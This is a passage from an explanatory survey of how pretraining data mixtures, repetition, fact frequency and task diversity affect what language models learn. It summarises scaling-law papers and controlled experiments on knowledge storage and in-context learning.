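with h_i as the share of domain i and C_i and γ_i as constants to fit. Model size N and the number of training tokens D do not appear in the mixture term, so the law gives the same best weights at every scale. A second version, the joint law, lets A and B depend on the mixture as well, so the best weights can move as the model or the training run grows.

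With seven domains, the additive law has 19 constants and the joint law has 33, so the joint law fitted the small runs more closely. In tests on language models with three and seven billion parameters, however, the additive law gave better predictions for books, GitHub and two kinds of web text, while the joint law did better on scientific papers. The errors on these domains were all below about 2.6 per cent. The runs used for fitting took about 2.5 × 10²² FLOPs, four times as much as training the seven-billion-parameter model, so this approach saves compute only when the final run is much larger or the developer can reuse the law for several targets.

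### Marin's 200 buckets

Marin's data pipeline, Datakit, applies the procedure to 152 datasets, which contain roughly 23.1 trillion tokens after duplicates and benchmark answers are removed. Most of the text comes from a few large collections assembled by organisations such as NVIDIA and Hugging Face, and the smallest datasets are nearly eight orders of magnitude smaller than the largest. Because some datasets cover the whole web and others only programming-interview questions, Held and colleagues regrouped the documents instead of weighting each dataset.

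An embedding model, which converts each document into a vector, sorted the documents into 40 topics without labelled examples. A separate model scored their quality and placed each one in one of five bands, with different thresholds for code, prose and mathematics. This gave 200 buckets. The team trained just over 1,000 small models on different weightings of these buckets, fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the 200 weights, and used it to guide the final mixture.

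Held argues that the lower-quality bands are still useful because a model will be given a lot of messy text after training and should therefore be trained on some. Held also argues that some documents are good enough to repeat many times.

The pipeline supplied Marin's largest run, which *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) announced in September. The model has 535 billion parameters, uses 23 billion of them per token, and trained on 18 trillion tokens. At natural proportions it would not have needed to repeat any documents, but any bucket given more than about 1.3 times its natural share had to repeat some. The run finished on 5 November. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) plots the training loss and marks an update to the data mixture and then a second mixture phase, so the proportions changed during training. Marin trained only one model of this size, and without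 a second trained on natural proportions, there is no way to measure how much the 1,000 proxy runs contributed.

### Why domains compete

Fitted curves describe how the loss on one domain depends on the weights of other domains, but they don't explain why. Dai and Zheng (2026) offer an explanation based on skills in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*. They assume that every domain needs many of the same common skills, such as basic grammar, and that rarer skills mostly belong to one domain. Within a domain, the frequency of skills falls as a power law, and a model of limited size learns the most frequent ones first.

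If a model has learned the x_i most common skills of domain i, its remaining loss there is c_i x_i^(−b_i), where c_i measures how much a missing skill adds to the loss and b_i depends on how quickly skills become rare. Training minimises the sum of these losses weighted by the mixture, and the skills from all domains have to fit within the model's capacity. If two domains differ only in their weights, h₁ and h₂, and we set b to 1 and ignore the skills they share, the best split of capacity is in the ratio √(h₁/h₂). An 80/20 mixture therefore gives the first domain twice as much capacity as the second, and raising the first domain's share further takes capacity from the second. The second domain's loss would then rise even if the model were trained on as many tokens from it as before.

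The amount of data has a separate effect. A model becomes more accurate at a skill as it sees more examples of it, and some domains need more examples than others, so the best weights shift towards domains that are harder to learn. Dai and Zheng report that a law built on these two effects fitted real losses better than the laws of Ye and Shukor, with fewer constants. They also report that constants fitted at small scale led to good mixtures for larger models. Rare skills surely overlap between real domains to some degree, but in tests on artificial data the law's errors stayed low when up to 40 per cent of rare skills overlapped.

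### When the model gets larger

Competition for capacity suggests that the best mixture should change with model size, since a larger model has room for skills that don't fit in a smaller one. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, looked for this effect by training small, medium and large models on one mixture of mathematics and factual knowledge. For mathematics, going from small to large improved the loss 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium. For knowledge, the ratio was 4.3. The two ratios should have been similar if each domain had kept the same share of capacity as the models grew.

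Their law for the loss on a validation set is

L = C + Σ_i K_i / (s_i^α_i M^β_i)

M is the model's size, and the s_i are the shares of a few underlying kinds of content, which the fitting procedure infers from the datasets instead of taking from their labels. If all the β_i are equal, size affects every term alike and the best mixture stays the same, but otherwise the best mixture changes with size. As an illustration with invented numbers, if the two terms are 1/(r M^0.2) and 1/((1 − r) M^0.3), the best ratio of r to 1 − r is proportional to M^0.05. If an even split is best at one size, a model 100 times larger needs about 56 per cent of its data from the first domain. A shift of that kind would be easy to miss between two neighbouring sizes but could still matter between a proxy and a frontier model.

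Li, Gu and Zhang fitted their law on models with up to seven billion parameters, of which 150 million were active for each token, and tested the mixtures on a model with 55 billion, of which 1.2 billion were active. Their method used half as much compute as earlier ones and improved benchmark performance by up to 3 per cent. They studied mid-training, a later phase on a smaller amount of high-quality data, so their numbers may not apply to the main part of pretraining.

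Results from small models can be applied directly to larger ones when the difference in size is moderate. Chen, Murray and colleagues trained small proxies and billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared how the mixtures ranked. The rank correlation was about 0.89 or higher for proxies with at least 15 million parameters, and 0.73 for proxies with one million. RegMix nominally used one-million-parameter proxies, though its published code builds models with closer to 15 million. Chen, Murray and colleagues also solved for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss, but the larger model did worse on it than on a compromise that moved the weights part of the way back towards natural proportions.

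### Choosing the trial mixtures

The proxy runs use most of the procedure's compute. Chen, Murray and colleagues found that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of domains, and recommend at least 3(m + 1) runs for m domains, which is 75 for 24 domains and 603 for Marin's 200 buckets. Earlier work had assumed the number would grow with the square of m.

Developers also keep adding and revising datasets, which would normally mean recalculating the whole mixture. Chen, Murray and colleagues keep the ratios between the unchanged domains and treat them as a single domain. Suppose three domains have weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and a fourth is added. If new proxy runs show that a split of 40 per cent for the old group and 60 for the new domain works best, the final weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Over five changes to a corpus that ended with 64 domains, this method took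 216 proxy runs instead of 832 and kept 95 per cent of the improvement. It works less well when old and new domains help with the same tasks. After adding a collection of code, for example, it is better to recalculate the weight of web pages about software too.

Most studies choose their trial mixtures at random, often near the natural proportions, so they barely test small domains. In one batch of eight RegMix trials, the share of scientific papers ranged from 3 to 47 per cent, but the shares of philosophy papers, Enron emails and medical grant records all rounded to zero. Those trials give almost no information about the effect of including a larger share of philosophy papers.

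Statisticians have long studied similar problems in the design of foods and chemical products, where the ingredients must also add up to 100 per cent. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, applied their methods to RegMix's published results. They used a Scheffé model, a type of equation from the 1950s designed for mixtures:

L = Σ_i β_i x_i + Σ_(i<j) β_ij x_i x_j

Each x_i is domain i's share of the mixture. Each β_i is the predicted loss from training on domain i alone, and each β_ij measures how far the loss from mixing domains i and j departs from the weighted average of their separate losses. Suppose two domains give losses of 3.0 and 3.2 separately and their β_ij is −0.8. An even mixture would have a loss of 3.1 without the interaction and 2.9 with it, lower than for either domain alone. For 17 domains the full equation has 153 terms, so Mao and Du used a penalty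 that sets weak terms to zero. Several domains that looked poor on their own were useful in combination, especially with web text, so dropping a domain because it did badly by itself could be a mistake.

The same approach can guide the choice of trial mixtures. An I-optimal design minimises the average variance of the model's predictions over all possible mixtures. In a simulation based on RegMix's results, such a design recovered the ranking of mixtures with about 25 per cent fewer runs. No new proxy models were trained for the simulation, so the saving in practice may differ.

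### How large the gains are

The largest gains are measured against natural or default proportions. DoReMi found weights with a small model and used them to train one 30 times larger on The Pile, which made training 2.6 times faster. In the experiment with 64 domains, Chen, Murray and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. Their best mixture took about a third of the steps to match the final score of natural proportions, and full recalculation improved average bits per byte by 12.2 per cent. They measured this on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and common-sense reasoning, the same kinds of task they had optimised the weights for. Natural proportions are a weak baseline here because most of the training tokens then come from general web text.

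In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested existing methods for choosing proportions, including DoReMi and the exponential law, on six combinations of sources with models of 160 million parameters. None of the methods consistently outperformed sampling all sources equally, and each did worse than equal sampling on at least one combination, by up to 6.9 points of perplexity.

The researchers traced the failures to the constants in the laws. Exponential curves, and straight lines over short stretches of training, both explained about 97 per cent of the variation in the real losses, but some methods set the constants badly. DoReMi's update rule, for instance, is equivalent to assuming that training on one domain does not affect the loss in any other. The Aioli method estimates these effects during the main run and adjusts the weights as it goes. It beat uniform sampling on all six combinations,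 though only by 0.27 points on average.

The choice of target probably explains part of this result. Chen, Hu and colleagues gave every domain equal importance, which favours equal shares. In the two-domain example above, an even split has an average loss only 0.0003 higher than the best mixture for that target. The gap is much larger when the first domain matters three times as much as the second. Learned weights help more when the domains differ greatly in size or usefulness and the target resembles neither the pool nor an even mixture.

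Lower loss also does not guarantee better performance on downstream tasks. *BiMix* (2024) compared its mixture with the one from Ye and colleagues on a billion-parameter model. Ye and colleagues' mixture lowered loss faster than the default proportions but scored about the same on downstream tasks, while BiMix's mixture did better on both. Most of these comparisons come from papers that introduce a competing method, so the reported margins deserve some caution.

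### What new weights cannot supply

Chen, Miao and colleagues define a mixture as a weighted average of the domains' existing distributions. No mixture can therefore make a particular case more common in the training data than it is in the domain where it is most common.

A developer might treat each shape in the first section's million scraped pictures as a domain. The developer can then set the share of hearts anywhere from zero to 100 per cent, but about 90 per cent of the hearts will be red, because the weights don't change what is inside a domain. Dividing the pictures by colour as well lets the developer give the black hearts extra weight, but this means repeating the same 5,000 pictures.

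Changing the weights cannot add the missing green hearts to the pool, and the proxy runs may not show that they are missing. If the target is held-out data from the same pool, it contains no green hearts either, so a mixture can look optimal even though the model fails on them. A developer who adds green hearts to the target can at least measure the failure. If the loss on them stays high under every trial mixture, the developer needs to add new pictures to the pool.

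## How frequency, repetition and junk text affect what a model knows

Even when a corpus includes a case, it has to appear often enough for a model to learn it. Facts are convenient for studying how often that is, because researchers can plant a fact in a corpus and later test the model on it. The best-controlled experiments use invented people, whose birthdays and employers appear nowhere else, so a correct answer cannot have come from another web page.

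### Stored but out of reach

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up 100,000 people and gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. A program turned these details into a six-sentence biography, picking each sentence from about 50 templates. They trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on the biographies, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested it on the same questions about the other half, for whom it had been trained on biographies but no questions.

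When each person had a single fixed biography, the model could recite the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions correctly. A model more than five times the size, trained on each biography 1,350 times, still failed. The only attribute with any real success was the birth date (33 per cent), which always came straight after the name.

Accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent when each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences. It was 41 per cent with five wordings in a fixed order, and about 70 per cent with five shuffles of the same sentences.

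To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict a person's details from the network's internal state at different points in the biography. When the model had trained on one fixed biography per person, the classifier for the employer was right about 2 per cent of the time until the position just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned that somebody born on 2 October 1996 who studied at MIT works for Meta, so it could not retrieve the employer from the person's name alone. When the model had trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifiers predicted all six details almost perfectly as soon as the name had appeared.

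Two other changes helped. Mixing questions about half of the people into pretraining gave 86.6 per cent accuracy on questions about the other half, even when each person had only one biography. Varying the biographies of only some people made facts about everyone else easier to retrieve. The web describes celebrities in many different ways, so their pages may help a model answer questions about obscure people. If a document exists in only one version, a developer can have another model write variations of it.

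### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge of this kind a model can hold. Picking one of 200 equally likely birth cities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and a person's details together take 47.6 bits. They calculated how many bits a model must have stored to predict names and details as well as it did, then divided that by its number of parameters.

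Each appearance of a fact in the training data, in any wording, counted as one exposure. One pass through a web crawl might expose a model a million times to the fact that Washington is the capital of the United States. After 1,000 exposures per fact, models with between one million and 500 million parameters stored a peak of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could store the details of roughly four million people. After 100 exposures per fact, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter.

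At 1,000 exposures per fact, the model's depth, width and architecture made little difference to how much knowledge it could store. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits did not reduce that capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits more than halved it. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with seven billion parameters could store more than the combined knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. That would require about 1,000 exposures to every fact, and an ordinary corpus repeats only well-known facts that often.

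The figure of 2 bits also depends on what the model is storing. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *It's All Training* (2026) explains that this estimate comes from models trained on random strings, which have no pattern to learn. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

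### Seven parts junk

Allen-Zhu and Li then diluted the useful biographies with junk. One-eighth of the training tokens described the people they wanted the model to learn about, and seven-eighths described people from a separate population of 100 million. Each person in that population appeared less than once on average, so the model learned almost nothing about them. The researchers trained for longer to keep the number of exposures to the useful facts the same. The table compares each result with a baseline of 100 exposures and no junk.

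| Junk text | Exposures to each useful fact | Capacity for useful facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| 100 million people | 100 | about 1/20 |
| 100 million people | 300 | about 1/3 |
| 100 million people | 600 | about 1/1.5 |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | about 1/1.3 |
| 1,000 people, described over and over | 100 | 1 |
| 100 million people, useful text labelled | 100 | about 1/2 |
| 100 million people, useful text labelled | 300 | 1 |

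The twentyfold loss, often quoted by itself, applies only to the second row. More exposures reversed most of the damage, and highly repetitive junk caused none. The label was a special token at the start of every useful biography. Its meaning was never given to the model, which must have learned during training that the text after the token was worth remembering. A web address at the top of each page could have the same effect, and corpus builders already have the addresses.

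The junk in this experiment had exactly the same form as the useful text, so without a label, nothing in the text distinguished the names that would come up again. Real spam tends to have its own vocabulary and layout, which may act as a label, so the loss from ordinary web junk is probably smaller.

### Facts that arrive all at once

Unlike this junk, ordinary web text always has something more for a model to learn. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with pages from FineWeb-Edu and trained models on 32 billion tokens. A model with 410 million parameters, given 1.28 million biographies, remembered almost nothing from them when they made up 30 per cent of the tokens or less, but got 80 per cent of the details right when they made up 40 per cent. When the researchers fixed the share of biographies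 and increased the model's size instead, accuracy also stayed near zero up to a certain size and then climbed quickly.

Longer training did not remove the threshold. With biographies at 20 per cent of the mixture, a 70-million-parameter model was trained on each one about 3,000 times over 512 billion tokens, and its accuracy was still close to zero. More exposures had largely solved the problem in the junk experiment, probably because the junk text about random strangers contained nothing else worth storing, whereas the web pages did.

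Gu and colleagues trace the jump to the same competition for capacity that Dai and Zheng describe. Suppose a model has room for M bits of information, and its loss on web text falls with M as A/M^α, plus a constant. One extra bit spent on web text then lowers that loss by αA/M^(α+1). One extra bit spent on the biographies lowers the loss on them by p, the frequency of each fact within the biographies. If biographies make up a share r of the mixture, storing them is worthwhile once

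r p > (1 − r) αA / M^(α+1)

The right-hand side shrinks as the model grows, because a large model has already learned the most useful things about web text. All the biographical facts have the same p, so they all become worth storing at the same model size. If the corpus contained only biographies, the facts would not compete with web text, and the amount learned would rise smoothly with model size.

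The inequality also implies a minimum frequency for any single fact, proportional to 1/M^(α+1). Gu and colleagues tested this with biographies that appeared at different rates. They measured an exponent of 1.15, fairly close to the 1.28 they had predicted from the loss on web text. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

A developer with a small, valuable dataset can therefore sometimes teach a model more of it by discarding part of it. In one experiment with the 410-million-parameter model, training on all the biographies gave an accuracy near zero. Keeping a random 56 per cent of them raised accuracy across the full set to 40 per cent, because each remaining biography appeared more often. Keeping 62.5 per cent left the frequency below the threshold, and accuracy was again close to zero.

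Stating the facts more briefly has a similar effect without discarding any. Gu and colleagues added short lines containing only a name, birth date and occupation to a dataset of Wikipedia biographies, while keeping the dataset at 10 per cent of the training data. When the short lines were 30 per cent as long as the original biographies, the model learned about 20 times as many facts as it did without them.

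These thresholds are a problem for the proxy runs described in the previous section. A small proxy may get no benefit from a dataset that would help a large model, and anyone following the fitted curve would then leave it out. Real datasets are less likely to show a clean jump, since the facts in Wikipedia, for example, vary in frequency and difficulty and would cross their thresholds at different points. An individual fact can still fall below its threshold. Gu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they planted exercises on calculating the slope of a line in a mathematics corpus.

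### Rare facts in real corpora

Researchers had noticed that models were weak on rare facts before these controlled experiments. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each trivia question. For a question about where Dante was born, these were documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25 per cent of questions with about ten such documents and more than 55 per cent of those with about 10,000.

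People given the relevant text did best on questions about the rarest facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that the documents were responsible for the correct answers.

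"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" gives reasons to doubt that more scraping would help much. The paper counted the documents relevant to each question in The Pile, C4 and three other corpora. The rank correlations between corpora ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that was rare in one tended to be rare in all of them. Larger models did better, but extending a straight line through the results, far beyond the sizes tested, suggested that high accuracy on rare facts would take around a quadrillion parameters. The paper describes letting a model look up documents when it answers as a more promising approach.

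Recent work has put model size and frequency into one formula. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of papers to narrow ones with fewer than 50. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 by checking its title, authors and other details against databases. The average score followed

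quality = σ(a log₁₀ P + b log₁₀ S + c)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. P and S explained 60 per cent of the variation across 16 models from four families, and 74 to 94 per cent within a single family.

Near the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in the number of works raised the score by about 0.08, while a tenfold increase in parameters raised it by about 0.22 in the Llama family. A model ten times larger therefore made up for a literature several hundred times smaller. However, S is only a rough measure of exposure. A topic with more papers also has more different papers to remember, which probably makes the effect of frequency look weaker than it is.

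Larger models still know rare facts less well than common ones. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) report that models still fail on rare, specialised and culturally specific knowledge, even though their average performance has improved. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) draws the same conclusion from earlier comparisons of different-sized models.

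### How often to repeat scarce text

The simplest way to give a model more exposure to a small dataset is to train on it repeatedly. In 2023, researchers who repeated whole corpora found that up to about four passes were nearly as good as new text, and many developers adopted four as a limit. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied the more common case, in which a developer repeats a small target dataset while the rest of the mixture stays fresh. They ran more than 2,000 training runs with models of up to about 800 million parameters. The target was German, French or Swahili text in some runs and mathematics, Wikipedia or scientific papers in others.

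The number of repeats, r, is

r = h D_total / D_target

where D_total is the length of the run in tokens, D_target is the number of unique target tokens, and h is the target's share of the mixture. The best r for predicting new target text rose with the length of the run and reached 15 to 20. Beyond some point, loss on the target started to rise because the model was memorising the particular documents it had seen.

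Sedova and colleagues describe the diminishing value of repeats with a quantity called effective data. The target text counts as

D_T = D_target [1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))]

where r₁ is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repeats lose value. If r₁ were 10 (an invented value), 20 passes would be worth about 9.5 passes of new text, and the twentieth would add only 16 per cent as much as the first. No number of passes could be worth more than 11. The formula for loss on the target domain is then

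D_eff = (1 − h) D_total + τ D_T

L = E + A/D_eff^α + γh

Here τ is the value of a target token relative to a generic one, and γ adjusts for the target's share. The other constants have the same roles as in the Chinchilla formula.

The generic text counts towards the first term of D_eff, which keeps growing however often the target text repeats. A model training on repeated German text and fresh English text keeps learning from the new English pages, and some of what it learns helps with German. Sedova and colleagues also think that the fresh text limits memorisation. When a whole corpus repeats, every update after the first pass comes from text the model has already seen.

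In one example, the researchers had 50 million tokens of German and trained each model on about 100 tokens per parameter. Their model with 101 million parameters was trained on about 10.1 billion tokens in total, and the best mixture weight for German was 9.5 per cent, or 960 million tokens, which is about 19 repeats. Their model with 539 million parameters was trained on 53.9 billion tokens, and the best weight was 1.9 per cent, or about 20 repeats. Using the smaller model's 9.5 per cent for the larger model would have repeated the German text about 100 times. When data is scarce, it is therefore better to carry over the number of repeats between runs than the mixture weight.

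Long training runs need looser filters, partly to avoid too much repetition. Sedova and colleagues measured this trade-off by training on different slices of a crawl ranked by DCLM's quality classifier. After 30 billion tokens, the top 1 per cent, which contained only 26 million tokens, gave a loss of 2.80 at its best share of the training data, while the much larger slice from the 90th to the 99th percentile gave 2.33. When the researchers cut the slices to the same size, stricter filtering worked better.

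For a given model size, the law predicted the later half of training well from the first half. Compared with the best share found by trial, the shares it recommended wasted a median of 26 per cent of the training tokens, while those recommended by a formula that treated repeats as new text wasted 88 per cent. The law describes memorisation less well. With h fixed, D_eff can only grow as training continues, so the predicted loss always falls, but the measured loss sometimes rose. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the best number of repeats for a frontier model could be quite different.

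Twenty repeats may be best for predicting German in general but too few for a model to store a particular fact. A fact mentioned on only one page would get 20 exposures, all in the same wording, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed 100 exposures to store even 1 bit per parameter.

### One pair of corpora, two rankings

The best corpus can also depend on the skill being tested. *Different Corpora, Different Skills* (Vaira, Chavales and Nugues, 2026) compared the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with the BabyLM 2026 corpus, a mixture of speech to children, dialogue, simple Wikipedia articles and similar text. *Britannica* articles average about 1,090 words, with sentences of about 20 words. BabyLM documents average fewer than nine words because many are single remarks.

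The researchers took samples of 10 million and 37 million words from each corpus. On each sample, they trained "teacher" models with 360 million or 705 million parameters and "student" models with 58 million. Some students learned from the text alone, while others also learned to match the teachers' predictions, a technique called distillation. Corresponding models had the same architecture and training recipe, and the researchers trained each model twice from different random starting points.

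One of the tests, BLiMP, measures whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Another, Entity Tracking, measures whether a model can identify the final state after a described series of changes, such as objects moving between boxes. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the distilled students in the first set of runs.

| Corpus | Words | Grammar (BLiMP) | Entity Tracking |
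|---|---|---|---|
| *Britannica* | 10 million | 64.7 | 37.1 |
| BabyLM | 10 million | 71.8 | 14.8 |
| *Britannica* | 37 million | 66.0 | 21.8 |
| BabyLM | 37 million | 76.3 | 17.1 |

Across all the teachers and students, BabyLM did better than *Britannica* in all 20 comparisons on BLiMP, which tests grammar, but *Britannica* did better in 18 of 20 on Entity Tracking. Testing only grammar would have missed *Britannica*'s advantage. The two were nearly tied on a test of basic world knowledge, so *Britannica*'s advantage in tracking objects does not come from teaching models more facts.

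The grammar result is more secure than the tracking result. Random guessing scores 20 per cent on Entity Tracking, so the *Britannica* student trained on 37 million words was barely better than chance. With 10 million words, distillation widened the gap from 3 points to 22 in the first set of runs, but in the second set the ranking reversed among students trained without distillation. BabyLM also produced 1.37 times as many tokens as *Britannica* from the same number of words. When Vaira and colleagues gave four of the BabyLM models the same number of training steps as their *Britannica* counterparts, BabyLM stayed ahead on grammar in all four comparisons and *Britannica* stayed ahead on tracking in three.

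Vaira and colleagues suspect that long passages about one subject help a model keep track of things, but their two corpora differ in formality, topic, sentence length and document length. Testing that explanation would require corpora that differ in only one of these ways.

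## What unplanned variety in web data teaches

Articles from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* seem to help a model learn to track where an object ends up after several moves between boxes, although nobody wrote them for that purpose. The best arguments for scraped corpora rest on similar examples at a larger scale. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and CLIP could name objects in sketches and unusual photographs, even though neither model's corpus was built to teach these abilities. Researchers have since tried to find out whether such models learned something general from the variety in their data, or whether the data already contained most of what the tests covered.

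### Learning from examples in the prompt

Suppose a prompt contains the lines "brask: fruit", "tolven: tool" and "mirrip: fruit", followed by "tolven:". Because the words are invented, a model can work out the answer, "tool", only from the earlier lines. This is in-context learning, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas in-weights learning stores information in the parameters during training.

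Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the properties of training data that lead to in-context learning. They used Omniglot, which contains 20 drawings of each of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Every training sequence showed eight characters with numerical labels and then a ninth, whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could succeed by memorising labels. In some sequences, which the researchers called bursty, the ninth character appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could also copy the label from those earlier appearances.

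The models were then tested on two characters that were not in the training data, labelled 0 and 1 at random, so only the context could give the answer. Models trained on more bursty sequences did better on this test but worse at recalling memorised labels. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, also improved in-context learning, as did giving each character several possible labels or using more varied drawings of it.

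Ordinary text has similar properties. A surname may appear nine times in one news article and then not again for a million pages. Such a name is hard for a model to store in its parameters, but the model can easily predict the repeats by looking back a few sentences.

Most of these models were good at only one kind of learning. A model did both well when the frequency of the r-th most common character was proportional to 1/r^α, with α close to 1. It memorised the labels of the ten most common characters and used the context for new ones. Word frequencies in natural languages follow roughly the same curve. Recurrent networks (an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time) never learned in context from the same sequences, so the data alone was not sufficient.

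These results are a problem for a designer who wants the same number of examples of every combination. The 3,200 designed pictures in the first section, with 100 for each combination, have no rare classes and no bursts. Web text already contained both, but a designer could add them deliberately only after learning that they matter.

### How many tasks a model needs

Chan and colleagues tested models on new characters, but the task was always to match a character with its label. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of tasks in training and then tested models on new ones. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs, x, and an output, y, equal to w·x plus random noise. The model had to predict the next output.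 Training used a fixed set of M tasks, with fresh examples each time.

There are two sensible ways to make this prediction. A memorising predictor assumes that the task is one of the M from training and averages them, giving task i a weight proportional to

exp(−S_i / 2σ²)

where S_i is the total squared error that task i would make on the examples in the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Ridge regression instead estimates w from the prompt alone:

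ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X holds the inputs, y holds the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is the best method when w can be any list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution.

Suppose each task is to multiply the input by a number w, and the training tasks used only w = 1 and w = 3. The prompt gives two examples, 1 → 5 and 2 → 10, so the correct output for an input of 3 is 15. With σ² at 0.25, the memorising predictor puts practically all its weight on w = 3, the closer of the two values to 5, and predicts 9. Ridge regression estimates w as 25/5.25, or about 4.76, and predicts 14.3.

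The transformers trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. Those trained on more tasks behaved more like ridge regression. The effect of adding examples of the same tasks changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more examples pushed the model towards memorisation. Above it, they brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though memorising the tasks would have given a lower training loss. So more data could help or harm performance on new tasks, depending on how many different tasks it contained.

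The threshold roughly doubled each time the length of w doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32 numbers. This is encouraging, because the number of tasks needed to fill the space densely would grow exponentially with that length. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Larger models may need more varied data because they can memorise more, although widening the larger transformer further did not change its threshold.

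### When generalisation fades

Later experiments showed that a model can learn the general method and then lose it. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on regression, on classification and on guessing the mix of coloured balls in an urn. At intermediate numbers of tasks, all three kinds of model first generalised and later switched to memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The general method is simpler, so training finds it early, but memorisation fits the training tasks better and replaces it once the model has seen enough examples. The delay before the switch grows faster than the number of tasks.

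Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence of two thresholds. They used sequences from Markov chains, in which a fixed table gives the probability of each next symbol based only on the current one. Below the lower threshold, the model memorised the tables. Between the thresholds, it first learned to count which symbols had followed the current one earlier in the sequence, a general method that works for any table. With enough further training, it switched to memorising. Near the upper threshold, the period in which it used the general method roughly quadrupled each time the distance to the threshold halved. Above the upper threshold, the model appeared to keep the general method indefinitely, probably because it could no longer store the tables reliably.

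*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, a theoretical paper from 2026, again finds memorisation with few tasks and generalisation with many. Other properties of the data also matter. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that in-context learning can persist instead of fading when the context contains the same exemplar as the query.

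The tasks also have to differ enough from each other. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) treated each regression task as an arrow of fixed length in ten-dimensional space. They trained each model on arrows within a chosen angle of one fixed direction, so 180 degrees covered the whole space. Models trained on angles below about 120 degrees did well only on tasks from the training range. Models trained on wider angles did equally well everywhere, even on arrows pointing almost directly away from the centre of the range. A predictor that had memorised the training tasks could not do this, because its best estimate would be the nearest arrow inside the range.

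However, directions within 120 degrees of a given one make up most of the space. They account for about 94 per cent of all directions in ten dimensions and 75 per cent in three, where the threshold was about the same. The models generalised to a region they had never seen, but only after training on most of the space. When the training tasks were widely spread but too few, the models failed even on new tasks inside the training range. Goddard and colleagues also cite experiments in which transformers failed when the inputs came from a different distribution, or when the new tasks were at right angles to all the old ones.

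### From regression to language models

How far these thresholds apply to language is unclear, because nobody knows how to divide web text into tasks and count them. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) adds that researchers generally cannot verify that a task was absent from a real model's pretraining, because complete training corpora are usually unavailable.

Language models also vary in how they use a prompt. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models prompts in which copying a nearby example led to one answer and applying the rule led to another. About a third of the models favoured the copied answer. Training on synthetic documents containing definitions of word endings, followed by questions about them, shifted models towards the rule. Adding designed data can therefore strengthen an ability that varies among models trained on broad text.

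Models may not need web text to learn in context. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) reports in-context learning on six tasks after training on corpora generated through self-play, without any human text. Fixed kinds of synthetic data did much worse. Text from a random grammar mainly taught models to recall associations, and a generator based on a universal prior produced little evidence of in-context learning. The useful variety does not have to come from people, but generating a lot of random structure did not produce it.

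### What made CLIP robust

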